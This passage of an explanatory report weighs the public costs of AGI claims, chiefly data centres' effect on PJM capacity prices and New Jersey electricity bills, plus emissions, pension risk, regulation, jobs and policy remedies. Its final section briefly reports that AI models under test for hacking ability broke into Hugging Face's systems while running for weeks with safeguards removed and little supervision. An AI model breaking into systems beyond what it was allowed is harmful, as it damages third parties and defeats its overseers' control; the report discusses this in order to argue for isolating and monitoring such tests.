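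For the year that began in June 2025, the auction price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day, and the total cost rose from about $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Lahvis and colleagues report that average electricity bills in New Jersey were 17 to 20% higher in 2025 than in 2024. For a typical household, this meant over $20 more a month, according to CBS News' *New Jersey customers will pay over $20 more per month*.

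Finding out how much of that $20 came from AGI claims requires knowing how much of it came from the auction, how much of the auction price was due to data centres, how much of the data centres' use was for AI, and how much of the AI development was due to AGI claims.

The president of New Jersey's regulator blamed the increase on capacity costs, according to WHYY's *New Jersey ratepayers will catch a break on electricity prices*. The later figures are based on the simplest assumption, that the auction caused the whole increase. This makes them slightly too high, since New Jersey's customers have also been paying for years of new transmission lines.

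Estimates of the data centres' share differ. According to RTO Insider, the market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion to them, about three-quarters of the increase. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy E3, attributes about half of the price increase to growing demand, mainly from data centres. It attributes the rest mostly to power plants closing and to stricter rules on how much capacity PJM must buy and how much each plant counts for. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group with an interest in the lower figure, paid for the report and reviewed it before publication.

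The two estimates can both be right, because they use different methods. Suppose the price would have been $30 with neither data centres nor new rules, $60 with only the data centres, $100 with only the new rules, and $270 with both. Removing the data centres would save $170 of the $240 increase, or 71%, and removing the new rules would save $210, or 88%. These shares add up to more than 100% because each cause increased the other's effect on the price. The monitor removed only the data centres. Beer and colleagues averaged the effect of each cause over every order in which the causes could have arrived. In this example, the data centres would add $30 if they came first and $170 if they came second, so their share would be $100, or 42%. The monitor's method is better for a household that wants to know what it would have paid without the data centres, while Beer and colleagues' method is better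 for dividing responsibility among several causes.

The monitor's figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and run company payrolls. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that worldwide electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres. AI therefore probably accounts for a large part of PJM's expected growth, plausibly anywhere from half to nearly all of it.

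Nobody has measured how much of the AI construction depends on AGI claims, and a range from a tenth to a half is a guess. The IEA reports that the main AI companies' active users tripled in a year and their revenue grew fivefold, so they would need many more data centres even if they expected AI to stop improving now.

| Part of the monthly increase | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole increase | $20 | $20 | Reported |
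| Due to data centres | $10 | $15 | Half to three-quarters, from the two estimates |
| Due to AI | $5 | $15 | Half to all, assumed |
| Due to AGI claims | $0.50 | $7.50 | A tenth to a half, assumed |

There is good evidence that AI data centres have raised bills in New Jersey, but not that AGI hype is responsible for the whole $20. A figure near the bottom of the range seems more likely than one near the top.

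A later figure suggests that the $10 to $15 for data centres is about right. From January to July 2026, their capacity costs added $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9%, to PJM's wholesale price, according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). At that rate, a household that uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $7 a month. Households probably pay more than that, because the rate is an average for all PJM customers, including factories, which use power steadily and so need less peak capacity per unit of power.

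Expectations do affect what the public pays, though not mainly expectations of AGI. Utility Dive reports that the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of four auctions to data centres. In the first three auctions, data centres accounted for about $23.1 billion, according to an earlier Utility Dive article, and $21.3 billion of that, more than 90%, came from forecast demand beyond what existing data centres used.

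Those forecasts are based largely on developers' requests to utilities for connections, and many of the proposed data centres may never be built. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's electricity customers, objected that the forecasts for 2028 included 32 gigawatts of new data centres. At about $30 billion per gigawatt, these would cost roughly $1 trillion to build in PJM's region alone. But forecasts are sometimes too low. Lahvis and colleagues report that in summer 2025 demand at two utilities was 12 to 14% above forecast, while at three others none of the expected large customers appeared.

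### Where data centres lower bills

Outside PJM, data centres may have made electricity cheaper. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4%. They calculate that the growth of data centres from 2019 to 2024 reduced the average household's rate by 6%. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a large new customer can reduce the share everyone else pays.

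A simple comparison of states would be misleading, because companies build data centres where they expect cheap power. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of the motorways that a 1947 federal plan gave to each state, which should attract data centres without otherwise affecting electricity prices. They adjusted for population and the size of the economy. But motorways also attract factories and warehouses, whose demand could have lowered prices too. The link between the planned motorways and data centres is also statistically rather weak, although the main result survives a test designed for that problem. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute that power companies fund.

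The paper's data end in 2024, before New Jersey's bills jumped, and it warns that supply shortages could reverse the effect. Evidence from PJM suggests that this has happened there.

Household electricity costs could rise in Texas next. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled 371 announced projects that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, the projects added 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Allowing new gas plants near the data centres reduced the increase to 0.92 cents. The model assumes the most optimistic case, in which companies build everything they have announced.

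### Emissions

The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2% of all emissions from electricity generation. These emissions harm everyone, including people who never use AI.

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the race to build AGI could hasten irreversible climate change, and that climate change is a more serious threat than AGI itself. The argument works even if AGI is impossible, because a data centre's emissions are the same whether or not its owner ever builds AGI.

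However, they overstate the quantity when they write that AI's energy demand will reach 3% of global consumption by 2030. The IEA's figure of about 3% is a share of electricity, which is only around a fifth of the energy people use, and it covers all data centres, not just those for AI. Extra emissions do harm at any level, but 2% of one sector's emissions won't determine whether the world warms by 1.5 degrees or 2.8. The IEA also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, if companies overcome the obstacles to using them. That estimate is optimistic too, and it doesn't depend on AGI.

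### Pensions and banks

Most people with a pension own shares in AI companies. Suppose a pension fund has 60% of its money in shares, and 30% of those shares are in companies that depend on AI. If the AI-dependent shares halve in value, the fund loses 9%. The worker bears the loss if the pension depends on the fund's value, and the employer bears it if the employer has promised a fixed amount.

In October 2025 the economist Gita Gopinath, formerly second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in The Economist that a fall in shares as large as the one after the dotcom boom would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. Banks could lose money too, since AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed heavily and often finance one another. If governments had to rescue a bank, taxpayers would pay even if they owned no shares.

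These estimates describe a fall in the whole market, which could have many causes. Part of the loss would only cancel earlier paper gains. The real cost would be the money people had spent because they felt richer, and the data centres companies had built but couldn't use. AGI claims would be responsible only for the part of the boom that depended on them, which may be modest if investors paid more attention to revenue, as they did with Anthropic.

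### Rules, research and jobs

Claims about AGI could also harm the public in ways that aren't financial. Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025. If it had become law, people rejected by an unfair hiring program might have waited a decade for protection. But the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and its supporters had also argued that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, mainly for two reasons that don't depend on AGI: technical standards weren't ready, and companies needed simpler rules.

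Hanna and Bender also worry that people who believe in AGI will abandon other useful research. The EU's funding for AI in science in 2026 and 2027 is only about a hundredth of the public money on offer for gigafactories. However, scientists will be able to use the gigafactories, and nobody has shown which projects would have received the money instead. The pursuit of AGI has also produced excellent narrow tools. DeepMind, which has always aimed at AGI, built AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

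Employers sometimes cut jobs that AI can't yet do. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The union said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts.

It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. American employers gave AI as a reason for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts that the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted in 2025. Some of them probably blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and other employers may have cut jobs because of AI without saying so. The Australian bank overestimated a product it was already using, so its mistake is evidence of harm from exaggerated claims about what AI products can do, not from predictions of AGI.

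### The cost of wrongly disbelieving

If the company leaders are roughly right, ignoring them will also do serious harm. By the same rule, that harm includes only what preparation would have prevented, not all the harm that AGI might do.

A data centre can open within two or three years, but planning and permits alone take at least three and a half years for a conventional power plant, Lahvis and colleagues report. Gas projects in PJM have waited an average of 7.4 years for a connection agreement. A grid operator that waited until it was certain of the demand would therefore be years late, and customers would face shortages as well as high prices. In its December 2025 auction, PJM bought about 6.5 gigawatts less capacity than its reliability target required. A price cap saved customers $13.1 billion over two auctions, but lower prices give companies less reason to build power plants.

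Public finances could suffer in a similar way. If a government gets half of its revenue from taxes on wages, and AI eliminates 10% of wage income within three years, revenue would fall by 5% just as more people claim unemployment benefits. Some of the lost wages would become profits, which the government could tax, but in Europe many of those profits would belong to American companies. New taxes and benefits usually take years to design and pass, so a finance ministry that waited until the jobs disappeared would probably have to borrow or cut spending in the meantime.

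Governments have made this kind of mistake before. The United States used millions of respirator masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. Replacing them would have cost very little compared with what the shortage cost in 2020. Preparing for AGI is harder, because pandemics had happened before and everyone knew what the masks were for. A government that believes AGI is coming still has to guess which preparations will help, and could easily spend billions on the wrong ones.

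### What is worth having either way

Some measures are useful whatever one thinks of AGI, such as making data centres pay the costs they cause. A New Jersey bill puts them in a separate class of customer that pays for its own energy and grid connections, according to the State of New Jersey. Beer and colleagues count 38 special tariffs for very large customers across the United States since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. These tariffs often include minimum payments, long contracts and exit fees, which protect households if a data centre closes early or never opens.

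Even when data centres pay for their own power lines, they still raise the price of the electricity that everyone else buys. In the Texas model, 68% of the increase came from wholesale prices and 32% from transmission charges. PJM's market monitor therefore wants data centres to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. The contracts would give developers a reason to build the power plants that data centres need, without making households pay if the demand never appears.

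The EU, which funds its gigafactories in two stages, could similarly publish in advance how much a gigafactory must be used, and for what kind of work, to receive the second and much larger payment. People who believe AGI is near should expect the gigafactories to meet these conditions easily, and sceptics would know that public funding could stop at a fifth of the cost.

Close supervision of dangerous tests is another such measure. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hattiangadi and colleagues blame OpenAI for removing many safeguards and leaving the models to run for weeks without adequate supervision, and they reject the idea that the models had "gone rogue". A rule requiring companies to isolate and monitor such tests would address both that complaint and Amodei's fear of more powerful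 agents, and the company running the test would pay for the precautions.
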